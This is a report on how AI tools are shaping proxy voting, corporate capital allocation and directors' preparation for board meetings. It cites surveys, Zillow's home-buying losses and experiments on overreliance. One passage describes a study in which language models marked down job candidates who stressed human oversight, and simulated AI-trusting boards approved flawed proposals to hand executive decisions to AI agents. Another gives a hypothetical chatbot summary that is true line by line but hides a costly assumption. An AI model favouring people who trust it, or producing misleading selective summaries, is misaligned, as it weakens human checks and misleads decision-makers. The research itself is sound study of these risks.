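In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced outside proxy advisers with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, for its votes at US companies. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the platform would manage voting, analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. Private Banker International wrote that, according to the internal memo behind that report, JPMorgan was the first major investment firm to stop using outside proxy advisers completely. Wells Fargo has also moved to an internal system.

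The change may be smaller than it sounds, because large investors already tailored or overrode the advisers' recommendations, as the law firm Cooley points out in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*. But an AI system run by the investor now does the research as well. Control over the criteria should therefore move from ISS and Glass Lewis to JPMorgan, but how much control the people who manage the money have depends on what they do with the recommendations.

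Published accounts don't make clear whether automated recommendations decide the result. In an opinion piece, *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, Torrenzano (2026) writes that JPMorgan will rely "solely" on the platform. But if portfolio managers receive recommendations, they can presumably reject them. JPMorgan has not published how often they do, or how often the platform is wrong.

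People could feasibly review the recommendations. At five minutes per item, 3,000 meetings with ten items each would take 2,500 hours, or about five people working full-time for three months. The SEC's investment management chief was therefore probably right to tell fund managers that AI could draft many recommendations almost for free, though he added that people would need to review the output. A firm could spend the savings on that review, or skip it and keep the money.

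Fund managers that do this work in-house also take back the conflict of interest they once handed to proxy advisers. JPMorgan's fund managers vote on executive pay at companies that buy services from its bank. Nothing suggests that anyone has configured Proxy IQ to please those clients, but an outsider would struggle to tell. ISS at least publishes guidelines, which Souther and Lee could feed to another model. A company's board would also find it harder to predict how a private system would treat its pay plan, so it might be less inclined to design the plan to suit the software.

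Researchers could use the votes that funds must publish to look for signs that JPMorgan's portfolio managers decide for themselves. If they do, funds that own the same company should sometimes vote differently, most often in contested elections. Identical votes would be harder to interpret, because the managers might have followed the software or discussed the vote and agreed on a position. To tell which, researchers would need JPMorgan to release the original recommendations alongside the final votes, with the date of each change and who made it.

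## Capital allocation: do people overrule the recommendation?

Directors who decide which projects, acquisitions, loans or payouts receive a company's money often see only the proposals that survived earlier rounds. They may overrule the software on every proposal they see and still never hear about the ones already rejected. By contrast, a portfolio manager who disagrees with voting software can still see every item on the ballot.

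### From a forecast to the board's vote

A manager who wants money for a project starts by forecasting what it will cost and earn. The finance department then discounts the earnings, because money next year is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 a year from now is worth $1 today. The discounted earnings minus the cost give the net present value, which is how much richer the project should make the company. Software can rank all the proposals by net present value per dollar spent and select from the top until the budget runs out. A committee of executives reviews the selected projects and sends the largest to the board.

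Suppose a hotel company is considering two projects that cost $10 million each. New bars would earn $6 million a year for two years, until they went out of fashion. Storm protection would save $1.1 million a year for twenty years.

| Discount rate | Value of the new bars | Value of the storm protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | $1.0 million | $2.6 million |
| 10% | $0.4 million | −$0.6 million |

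The storm protection ranks first at a 6% discount rate and drops off the list at 10%. The person who enters the rate therefore has more influence over this choice than a director who reads both proposals carefully. The forecasts matter just as much, because at 10% the bars would lose money if they earned only 5% less than their manager predicted.

### Ten projects out of 200

Suppose the company has 200 proposals costing $10 million each and a budget of $100 million. The software ranks them, and the top ten go to the board.

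The directors can reject any of the ten projects the software recommends, which gives them 1,024 possible decisions. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten projects from 200, and the directors can approve only one of those combinations. Most of the others would be terrible, so the comparison exaggerates what the board has lost, but the directors have no way to find the good ones. Rejecting a project does not help much, because the money stays in the bank or goes to the software's eleventh choice.

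Ranking also favours projects whose forecasts happen to be too high. Suppose the true values of the 200 projects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million, and the forecasting errors follow the same curve. The ten top-ranked projects will then have an average forecast value of about $2.9 million but an average true value of about half that. This gap arises even if managers forecast honestly, and it will be wider if they learn roughly what score a project needs and adjust their forecasts to reach it.

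A board has better ways to control the result than voting on the ten recommended proposals. It can approve the discount rate, ask to see the ranking recalculated at a different rate, and set aside part of the budget for projects the formula undervalues, such as storm protection. It can also read ten proposals drawn at random from the other 190.

### Decisions below the board's limit

Boards usually decide on the largest investments themselves and let managers approve anything below a set amount. Decisions below that limit are more automated. A lender makes thousands of similar loans, so a model can be trained on past results, and one bad loan costs little. A company may make only one large acquisition in five years, so software is more likely to help someone prepare for the deal than to decide on it. That help can be considerable. Krafton's chief executive, for example, used a chatbot to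 plan a takeover.

Small decisions can add up to far more than the board's limit. If managers may spend up to $1 million on a purchase without board approval, a program can buy 10,000 houses at $400,000 each, or $4 billion in total, without ever exceeding the limit.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. At that year's average selling price of $387,600, the purchases would have cost about $3.75 billion.

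According to its 2021 annual report (*Form 10-K*), Zillow Group priced homes using algorithms and in-person evaluations. It had to estimate the resale price, the time needed to sell, and the costs of renovating, holding and closing. The company warned that its pricing model could miss local details, such as a home's position on a hill. Zillow's public estimates, which were not the same as its offers, had a median error of 7.26% for homes that were not on the market, or about $28,000 on an average home.

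Owners know their homes, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Zillow would therefore have bought too many of the homes it had overvalued, much as the hotel company's board ends up with the projects that have the most favorable forecasts. If Zillow had bought every home it priced, its overestimates and underestimates would have largely cancelled out.

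People could also change the prices. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington let investors sue as a group and summarised their allegations without ruling on whether they were true. According to the investors, the programme at first based its offers on an algorithm and the views of specialist pricing analysts. By early 2021 it was behind its rivals, so managers started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Purchasing managers began adding "overlays" that raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand.

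An extra 7% on an average home is about $27,000. Zillow's homes division had a gross margin of 5% in 2020, so paying that much more would have turned a profit into a loss unless resale prices also rose. Zillow later wrote down the value of its homes by $407.9 million. Spread over the nearly 18,000 homes that, according to the investors, Zillow admitted overpaying for, the write-down is about $22,700 per home, or 6% of the average selling price. That loss per home is close to the largest overlay, but a bad forecast or a cooling market could have produced a loss of the same size. Separating these causes would require comparing homes that had overlays with similar homes that did not.

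There is little doubt that the overlays existed. Zillow contends that it first revealed them on 9 and 17 November 2021, according to an appeals court ruling reproduced in the appendix to its US Supreme Court petition (Zillow Group, 2026). Their effect is still in dispute. Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow was asking the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling that let the class action proceed, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

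Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October 2021, citing a shortage of renovation capacity. On 2 November the board decided to close the programme. According to the annual report, its reasons were unpredictable home prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, which the pandemic and shortages of labour and supplies had made worse. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of price forecasts "far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021). The homes division lost $881.5 million before tax that year, and the company planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

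The board therefore kept control of whether Zillow bought homes at all, but used it only after the company had spent billions. It is unclear whether the directors knew about the overlays before then. If the allegations are right, people overruled the algorithm on a large scale and made the outcome worse, because they wanted to buy more homes than its prices would allow. In that case, the frequency of overrides would have suggested strong human control without showing that the overrides did harm.

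### Executives who receive AI advice

A growth target gave Zillow's managers a reason to depart from the algorithm. Experiments can remove such pressures and test how people respond to the advice itself. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. The executives trusted advice from an AI system more than advice from a person. AI advice made them more inclined to invest and more confident in the quality of the decision, partly because they thought the process behind it was more structured.

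Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, but trusting AI more than a human adviser is not necessarily a mistake, since the AI's advice may be better. The experiment is good evidence that the label "AI" can make a recommendation more persuasive, but weaker evidence about real investments, because the executives were not spending their company's money and would not be held accountable for the results. They also answered before ChatGPT existed, and may since have become more trusting or more wary.

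In *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, the same two researchers report that some executives invested up to 18% more than others on identical AI advice, depending on how they usually made decisions. If one executive would put $10 million into a project, another might put in $11.8 million. A recommendation can therefore strongly influence an executive without determining how much they invest.

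A newer experiment measured how far people follow a recommendation, although its subjects were ordinary employees. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean workers with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each then received one of two AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, and could revise the allocation, which 81% did. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the change it suggested. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios.

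An aggressive recommendation to put 80% of the money in shares would lead people to put about 18 percentage points more in shares than a conservative recommendation of 30% would. Whoever configures the advice can therefore shift the result considerably, even when everyone is free to ignore it. Half of the participants also received a short rationale with the recommendation, and it made no detectable difference. That is a little discouraging for a board that hopes explanations will make managers more critical of software.

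People dividing up a pension can follow part of the advice, but directors voting on an acquisition have to approve or reject the deal. The participants also made their own choice before seeing the advice, so they already had a position to stick to. A director who sees the recommendation before forming a view might follow it more closely. Companies could easily copy the order used in the experiment by asking the investment committee to write down a figure before opening the software's report.

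*Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomised experiment with 976 managers that compared a purpose-built system of AI agents for strategy with general AI assistance and with no AI. It examines how the managers reasoned and what strategies they formed, a broader question than whether they would accept a particular investment. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments in advance, lists a trial that comes closer to a board's work. Participants watch a short video on strategic reasoning, then decide on an acquisition and write a brief strategy for it. One group has only Google Search to help, while two others get different kinds of AI help. The trial's end date was 31 May 2026, and its organisers have promised to publish the results, data and code.

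### Venture capital and familiar ideas

Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, provide evidence from decisions with real money at stake. Dozens of these funds have built software that automatically tracks startups and scores their prospects. VITAL, the Hong Kong fund's algorithm, did a similar job for biotechnology.

Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* compares the investments of funds that adopted such technology with those of funds that did not. The adopters shifted towards startups whose businesses resembled earlier ones. Bonelli measured this by comparing the text of each startup's business description with those of startups in the same industry that venture funds had already backed. The adopters became better at avoiding failures among these similar startups, but less likely to pick the rare breakthrough, which he defined as a startup that listed its shares on a stock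 exchange or obtained highly cited patents. In an interview with HEC Paris, *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, he explains that past data is informative about companies like those in it, but not about breakthroughs.

A fund can have fewer failures and still make less money. In a hypothetical example, a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups. Without software, 60 return nothing, 35 return $2 million each and five return $30 million each, for a total of $220 million. With software, only 50 return nothing and 47 return $2 million each, but just three return $30 million each, and the total falls to $184 million. Real early-stage funds also tend to depend on a few very large successes.

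Funds that adopt software may already have been more cautious. Bonelli addresses this using the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made it much cheaper to start a software or web business. Funds specialising in those industries then had many more startups to consider, and so a stronger reason to automate the first round of screening. Their investments changed in the same way, which suggests that the software was responsible. The argument would be weaker if cheap computing had also led people to found more imitative startups, because these funds would then have had more such startups to choose from.

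The hotel company's ranking software could have a similar effect. If the analysts trained it on the results of past projects, it would probably give high scores to another bar and uncertain ones to a kind of hotel the company had never built. The directors would see ten sensible projects and have no reason to think anything was missing. They could approve every one after a serious discussion, and the company would still gradually become more conservative than any of them intended.

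Venture funds are an imperfect guide to corporate boards, though. A fund's partners find the startups, choose the software and approve the investments themselves, whereas a corporate board relies on managers to find the projects and choose the software. A fund can tolerate a high rate of failure because one success may cover the losses on the rest, but few boards would accept losing their entire investment in half of their factories. Companies also have detailed records of their own operations, so their software may predict the results of a tenth warehouse more accurately than a fund's software can predict those of a startup.

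### AI that runs a simulated company

If software were clearly better than people at allocating money, boards would have less reason to worry that people rarely overrule it. Several tests published in 2026 measure how well AI agents do this by putting them in charge of an imaginary company.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each agent $1 million and a software company with no customers to run for 500 simulated days. The agent set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers. It could query the company's databases, but it had to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. Meanwhile, competitors improved their products and the economy changed. The score was the company's final cash balance.

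Most models went bankrupt before the end. Even in the best of three runs, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million. A simple program that followed fixed rules beat them all. The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early on, built up cash reserves and then became passive, and at one point lost all its customers. Claude Opus 4.7 started cutting costs and saving cash early.

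*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) put eight AI-run companies in the same market, so that each had to deal with the others' decisions. Every company started with $500,000 in cash and could revise its prices, stock, marketing and research spending every seven days for 500 days. In some runs, a fixed program called Rule CEO replaced one of the models. Each result in the table is the average change in company value from the start, across 24 companies, counting cash and unsold stock.

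| Who ran the company | Average gain or loss | Bankruptcies out of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,900 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,400 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 | 0 |
| Rule CEO | −$47,300 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,800 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,300 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,400 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,900 | 9 |

The two best models made money in a market where about two-thirds of the companies lost it. GPT-6 Astra kept cutting surplus stock and unused capacity, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity and then shrank as demand weakened. Doubao Seed 1.8 tended to copy DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes undercut them. Qwen's small profit is less certain because it became a loss in some repeated runs.

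The researchers chose the fixed rules in *CEO Arena* after a search through 75 simulated markets, so the rules suited this kind of market unusually well. Still, they outperformed five of the eight models, and a director can read them and know what they will do. A company that can find a decent fixed rule for its routine spending might reasonably prefer it to a slightly better agent that nobody can predict.

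Two other tests are closer to the work of a finance chief or a board. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models manage a company's finances for 132 simulated months. Each month the agent could do one of three things: update the accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Checking the company's true position therefore meant putting off raising money. Only 16% of the runs reached the end without running out of cash, and a model with 9 billion parameters did much better than a related one with 397 billion.

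*Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, which uses a different test also called CEO-Bench, covers moving capital between a company's divisions. It tested five models, all small or already old, on 13 scenarios in which four executives gave conflicting advice. The most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 plans. In one scenario, a division was growing fast but the company was short of cash. The two best plans moved 12% and 14% of the capital. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% because it followed the marketing chief's argument almost entirely, even though the finance chief warned about the company's loan conditions. A director who read only the final recommendation might have taken it for a balanced judgment of all four views. The researchers decided in advance what counted as an acceptable plan, so the scores partly measure agreement with them.

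All four tests measure competence, not influence, because no committee or board could refuse the agent's decisions. In a real company, influence also depends on whether anyone checks the system's recommendations and whether the chief executive follows them, so a poor system may have more influence than an excellent one. The results do bear on whether overruling AI is sensible. In *CEO Arena*, a company that gave GPT-6 Astra full control would usually have done well, while one that gave it to Doubao Seed 1.8 would have had a more than one in three chance of bankruptcy. A board that buys such a system therefore needs evidence of how well that particular system performs, beyond a general reputation for intelligence.

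### Override rates and rejected projects

None of this research measures how often managers or directors in a working company reject an AI system's investment recommendations. Such a measure would have to cover every stage of the decision, because board minutes may not show what executives changed earlier. Suppose the hotel company's software recommends ten projects, executives replace three, and the board approves the new list. The executives have overridden 30% of the recommendations and the board has overridden none. The minutes could be identical to those of a company where executives forwarded all ten recommendations unchanged and the board approved them.

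A log of changes to the software's original ranking would distinguish the two companies. Zillow's case suggests the log should also record whether each change raised or lowered spending. If people mostly override a system to approve spending against its recommendation, a high override rate may mean that managers are bypassing a spending control rather than exercising judgment.

It is harder to learn how rejected projects would have turned out. When an owner turns down an offer from a home buyer's algorithm, the home may later sell to someone else at a price researchers can look up. A startup that one fund rejects may get money from another. But if the hotel company never builds its storm protection, nobody will know exactly how much it would have saved. A ranking system can therefore reject good projects for years and still appear to perform well, because its record contains only the projects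 it ranked highly.

A company could find out by giving the tenth place each year to a project drawn at random from those ranked 11th to 50th. In the example, this would cost the hotel company about $400,000 a year in expected value, on a budget of $100 million. It would learn very little from one project a year, so several companies would need to pool their results, or one would have to run the same test on hundreds of smaller projects below the board's limit. If the randomly chosen projects did about as well as those the software ranked just above them, the directors would have good reason to ask what else was among the 190 projects outside the top ten.

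## Directors' own use of AI: do they check what it tells them?

A director who uses a chatbot to prepare for a board meeting chooses the software and writes the question herself. That gives her more control than she has over her company's ranking or screening systems. But she may be the only person who reads the answer, in which case nobody else can catch a mistake she misses.

### How many directors use AI

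Published figures for directors' use of AI range from 10% to 92%, mainly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The trade publication Corporate Board Member and the Diligent Institute, part of a company that sells board software, have surveyed American directors twice. Their *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2025) covers the first survey, and Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* covers the second. OnBoard (2026), which also sells board software, surveyed a mix of directors, executives and administrators. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) was produced with Orgbrain, which sells board software in Norway. Chandler's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) describes a survey by Board Intelligence. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), produced with the Society for Corporate Governance, is the only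 one that didn't involve a board-software company. Such companies have a reason to find that directors use AI a lot and that they use the wrong kind.

| Survey | Who answered | What the survey asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member, September 2025 | Directors of US public companies | Any use in board work, from "dabbling" to regular | 66% |
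| Corporate Board Member, June 2026 | 104 directors of US public companies | Use of generative AI in board work in the past six months | 82% |
| OnBoard, June 2026 | Directors among 531 respondents | Use in board work in the past six months | 92% |
| Lang and colleagues, January and February 2026 | 717 Norwegian board members | Frequent, occasional or experimental use | 73% |
| Deloitte, March and April 2026 | Company secretaries, lawyers and similar staff at US public companies (73 answers) | Whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months | 71% did not know |
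| Board Intelligence, summer 2026 | Just over 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs | Whether the board had discussed using AI in decisions | 98% had |

The apparent rise from 66% to 82% compares answers to two different questions. The first counted even directors who had only dabbled in AI, and *AI in the Boardroom* (Morrison, 2025) reports that only 10% of directors used it regularly at the time. The second counted anyone who had used it within six months. Corporate Board Member's article on the 2025 poll called it a "focus-group style survey" of a select group. Even if the 104 directors in the later survey had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 75% to 89%. Use very probably rose, since OnBoard's figure for directors also increased, from 69% to 92%, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

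Lang and colleagues' survey reached about 70,000 people through board associations, software customers and LinkedIn, and got 777 usable responses, or about 1%. More than half of the respondents use AI every day, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for Norway.

Deloitte's result is compatible with heavy use, because a company secretary wouldn't notice a director pasting a board paper into a chatbot at home. Directors don't seem to know much about one another's AI use either. In the Corporate Board Member survey, 49% had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case in which board material had gone into an unapproved tool. About 30% of the respondents had themselves used AI to summarise board papers or meeting materials, so it seems optimistic to reconcile the first two figures by assuming that those board members asked only general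 questions.

Board Intelligence measured only discussion of AI's role in decision-making, and the result is hard to interpret because two accounts of it differ. Chandler writes that 49% of respondents were discussing which parts of decision-making to delegate to AI, while Birchall describes the same 49% as reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

These figures show how many directors use AI, but not how much it influences them. A director who once asked a chatbot to explain an accounting term counts as a user, and so does one who read only its summary before voting. To measure influence, researchers would have to ask directors what they thought before they consulted the AI, and whether its answer changed a question they asked or a vote they cast. The Norwegian survey comes closest, with about 79% of users saying AI saved them time in preparation and 30% saying it helped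 their questioning in meetings.

### From summaries to arguments against a deal

Summarising is one of the most common uses. About 37% of the AI users in the 2026 Corporate Board Member survey had used it to summarise board papers, compared with 40% in Norway and 54% in OnBoard's survey. Directors also use AI to learn about technical subjects, compare the company with its competitors and draft questions for management. Risk committee members were more likely to draft questions this way (37%) than other directors (20%).

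Some of the board chairs in INSEAD Knowledge's account use AI to test their boards' thinking. An Austrian chair had a language model simulate scenarios for an acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal exceeded its risk appetite. A Dutch chair had Claude re-examine four of the board's conclusions. The output supported three, and the directors debated the fourth in more depth.

AI advice is also worth checking when it agrees with the board. A Finnish chair used ChatGPT to review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's, which made the directors more confident. If the notes he gave it already contained the board's conclusions, the match was weak evidence that those conclusions were right.

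Birchall reports that a director at one acquisitive company asks AI to argue against every deal, and that one chief executive has it play an activist investor. People can be reluctant to attack a colleague's proposal, so this may bring up objections that nobody would otherwise have raised. But a chatbot told to oppose every deal will also produce objections to good ones, and somebody still has to check which objections are true. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. Of these uses, this comes closest to handing over a decision, because the directors had failed to settle the matter themselves.

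In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, became the first company in the FTSE 100 share index to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Board Intelligence supplied the agent. According to Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, it handles confidential papers in a controlled environment with strict limits on access. Retail Banker International reports that Lloyds calls its use of such tools a trial and uses this one mainly to help executives prepare for meetings. Board Intelligence's chief executive hopes that a later version could interrupt a discussion to warn directors of a trap. Her company also told Chandler that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, has an AI member on its investment committee, which sounds closer to Kazakhstan's SKAI.

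A secure assistant reduces the risk of leaks, but directors still have to check its output. At Lloyds, executives and directors use the same assistant. An executive could use it to predict the board's questions, and a director could then use it to choose which questions to ask. Nobody has reported this happening, but any board that buys one assistant for both groups should consider the possibility.

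### A true summary that misleads

A hypothetical hotel company is considering buying a smaller chain for $90 million. The 300-page board pack values the chain at $110 million. Page 212 adds that this figure assumes the insurer will renew the chain's flood cover at the current price, which the insurer has not agreed to do. A director's chatbot produces this summary:

> Management values the chain at $110 million, well above the $90 million price. The properties are fully insured until 31 March. Management recommends approval.

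Every sentence is true. But suppose the new cover costs an extra $3 million a year. Over twenty years, at a discount rate of 10%, that cost has a present value of about $25.5 million. The chain would then be worth $84.5 million, and the company would be overpaying.

The director could check each sentence of the summary against the pack and find nothing wrong. If she read ten pages at random, she would have about a 3% chance of landing on page 212. She would do better to ask the chatbot which assumptions, if wrong, would turn the deal into a loss and which pages they are on, then read those pages herself. The chatbot may miss the insurance again, so it would help if another director read the valuation section in full.

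Deloitte found that only 8% of public companies expected directors to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy, while 28% had guidance on security, confidentiality or legal privilege. Companies have good reason to worry about confidentiality, partly because chat logs can become evidence in court, as Krafton's did. In Norway, 70% of board members named confidentiality and data security as a concern, and 69% named accuracy.

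In OnBoard's survey, 38% of respondents said that AI had harmed their board's effectiveness through problems with privacy and data, but only 14% said that unreliable output had done so. This may be because the output is usually reliable, or because directors seldom check it closely enough to notice errors.

### Experiments on checking

Experiments on overreliance have mostly tested people who are not directors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses occurred where the AI was better than the person, and were largest in decision-making tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used systems far weaker than today's, so the average is out of date. People who work with AI still face the difficulty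 of knowing when to override it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people check what AI tells them. They gave 1,372 participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

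In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong, to roughly 31% according to PsyPost. Across all three experiments, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty answers 73% of the time and overruled them 20% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when it was wrong.

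Accepting the answers may have been reasonable. On these figures, people would do worse with a chatbot than without one only if it were wrong more than about 62% of the time, assuming they kept trusting it as much. A director who believes everything her chatbot writes may well be better informed, on average, than one who barely reads the board papers. The danger is that the chatbot will occasionally be wrong about something important, and that her extra confidence will make her less likely to look for the mistake.

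The second experiment gave half of its participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, and the third paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that the payment and feedback made people far more likely to override the chatbot's wrong answers, though these still reduced their accuracy. Directors also work under time pressure, but they rarely get such prompt feedback, because they may learn only years later whether an acquisition was a mistake. A company could provide some by having its directors practise on old board papers in which staff had planted errors.

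An experiment that Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders published in July 2025 was closer to a business decision. As Dataconomy describes it, executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss their forecasts in small groups or consult ChatGPT alone, and had them revise their forecasts. The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts were less accurate.

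This study covered one share in one month, and if the price had jumped, the optimistic forecasts would have looked more accurate. One group had ChatGPT and the other had colleagues, so the overconfidence may have come partly from having nobody there to disagree. But language models seem prone to this kind of error. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models' forecasts extended recent trends in share returns, although individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow.

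A director who uses AI alone at home is in much the same position as the executives who used ChatGPT, except that she will later meet her colleagues. A board could also consult the AI together. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves describe a year of doing this with the executive team of Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes. The company had revenue of $85 million, according to the BCG Henderson Institute. Starting in October 2023, they put the team's meeting agendas into ChatGPT, asked it for questions and issues to discuss, and shared the output as each item came up. When the team considered outsourcing all its production, they asked ChatGPT for arguments on both sides and for what the company should keep in mind.

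Stadler and Reeves concluded that AI is a valuable team member because it differs from people. They assessed each method by interviewing the two brothers who run the company, and they had no comparison team, so they cannot show whether the AI changed or improved the decision to outsource. But the method has an advantage over private use, because everybody saw the same output and anyone who knew the factories could object to it immediately.

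### Simulated boards that trust AI

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, so how carefully a board checks AI output may depend on who its members are. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI hiring tools could fill organisations with people who trust AI, who would then approve bad proposals and give AI more power. The researchers tested the hiring and the approvals separately, and used language models in place of human directors.

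The hiring test used 566 real CVs, and GPT-4o rewrote the introduction of each in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one was sceptical and stressed verification and human oversight, one was neutral about AI and one did not mention it. Seven language models then chose between versions of the same CV. All seven tended to mark down the sceptical version. GPT-4o chose the trusting version over the sceptical one in between 81% and 90% of comparisons, depending on how many were ties. But the models did not consistently prefer the trusting version to the neutral one, so the bias was more against caution than in favour of enthusiasm. When GPT-4o scored merit separately from attitudes to AI, its preference for the trusting version over the sceptical one shrank but remained large.

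The effect nearly disappeared when the models compared different people. GPT-4o's margin in favour of the trusting candidate fell from 81 percentage points to about 6, which means it chose that candidate roughly 53% of the time. If a company filled a nine-member board this way, an average of 4.8 members would trust AI, compared with 4.5 if GPT-4o had no preference.

In the second test, GPT-4o simulated five-member boards in which every member had the same attitude to AI. The boards voted on business proposals. Some proposals had a fatal flaw, such as inconsistent arithmetic or a breach of regulations, that a careful reader could find in the text.

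| Attitude of all five simulated members | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral about AI | 100% | 77.0% |
| Does not mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions to AI agents, whether or not it was labelled as AI-written. The sceptical boards were stricter with proposals labelled as AI-written.

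The gap is very large, but it comes from giving one outdated model four different sets of instructions. The sceptical members were instructed to favour manual verification and human oversight, so it is not surprising that they found more flaws. Real directors do not get their attitudes from a paragraph of instructions, and few boards consist of five people who think alike. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the agents are not faithful models of human behaviour.

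The study also doesn't connect its two halves. The researchers assigned the boards' attitudes directly instead of filling the seats with candidates the software had chosen, and the small effect between different candidates suggests that such boards would have been mixed. Companies also usually find directors through nominating committees and search firms. A board would more plausibly become AI-friendly if these committees started looking for AI experts. In Deloitte's survey, 14% of public companies had considered AI expertise when recruiting directors in the previous six months. Recruiting experts could instead make boards more skeptical of AI, since experts may know best when to distrust it.

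### An independent source or a shared mistake

Corporate Board Member repeats the claim that AI will narrow the information gap between management and the board. The claim is most convincing when directors use AI to research competitors and markets. A summary of the board pack may help a director understand management's account, but she still relies on that account.

Ferreira and Li give a reason to doubt that AI helps boards even when it brings them new information. In one version of their model, the board sometimes discovers for itself that the chief executive has found a deal she cannot assess. This changes nothing, because the shareholders have already set her pay and chosen the board so that she prefers to ask the directors for help. If that arrangement fails and the chief executive hides her difficulties, an independent source of information would be worth much more than it is in the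 model.

The opposite worry is that all the directors will make the same mistake. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink. Suppose five directors are preparing to vote on the hotel chain. Each director who reads the pack has a 30% chance of noticing the flood insurance, and the chatbot's summary has a 70% chance of mentioning it.

| How the five directors prepare | Chance that at least one learns of the problem |
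| --- | --- |
| All five read the pack separately | 83% |
| All five rely on the same summary | 70% |
| Four rely on the summary and one reads the pack | 79% |
| Three rely on the summary and two read the pack | 85% |

The chatbot finds the problem more than twice as often as any one director, but the board does worse with it than without it if every director relies on it. If at least two directors still read the board pack themselves, the board does better with the chatbot.

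The first row probably overstates how well boards do without AI, because it assumes that directors miss things independently. Busy directors tend to read the same few pages. If all five read only an executive summary that omits the insurance, none of them will learn of the problem, and a chatbot that processes all 300 pages is a clear improvement. Directors spend so little time on their packs that AI summaries will probably help most boards, as long as a couple of members keep reading the originals. Boards whose members already read carefully have more to lose by relying on summaries.

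### A field experiment in the boardroom

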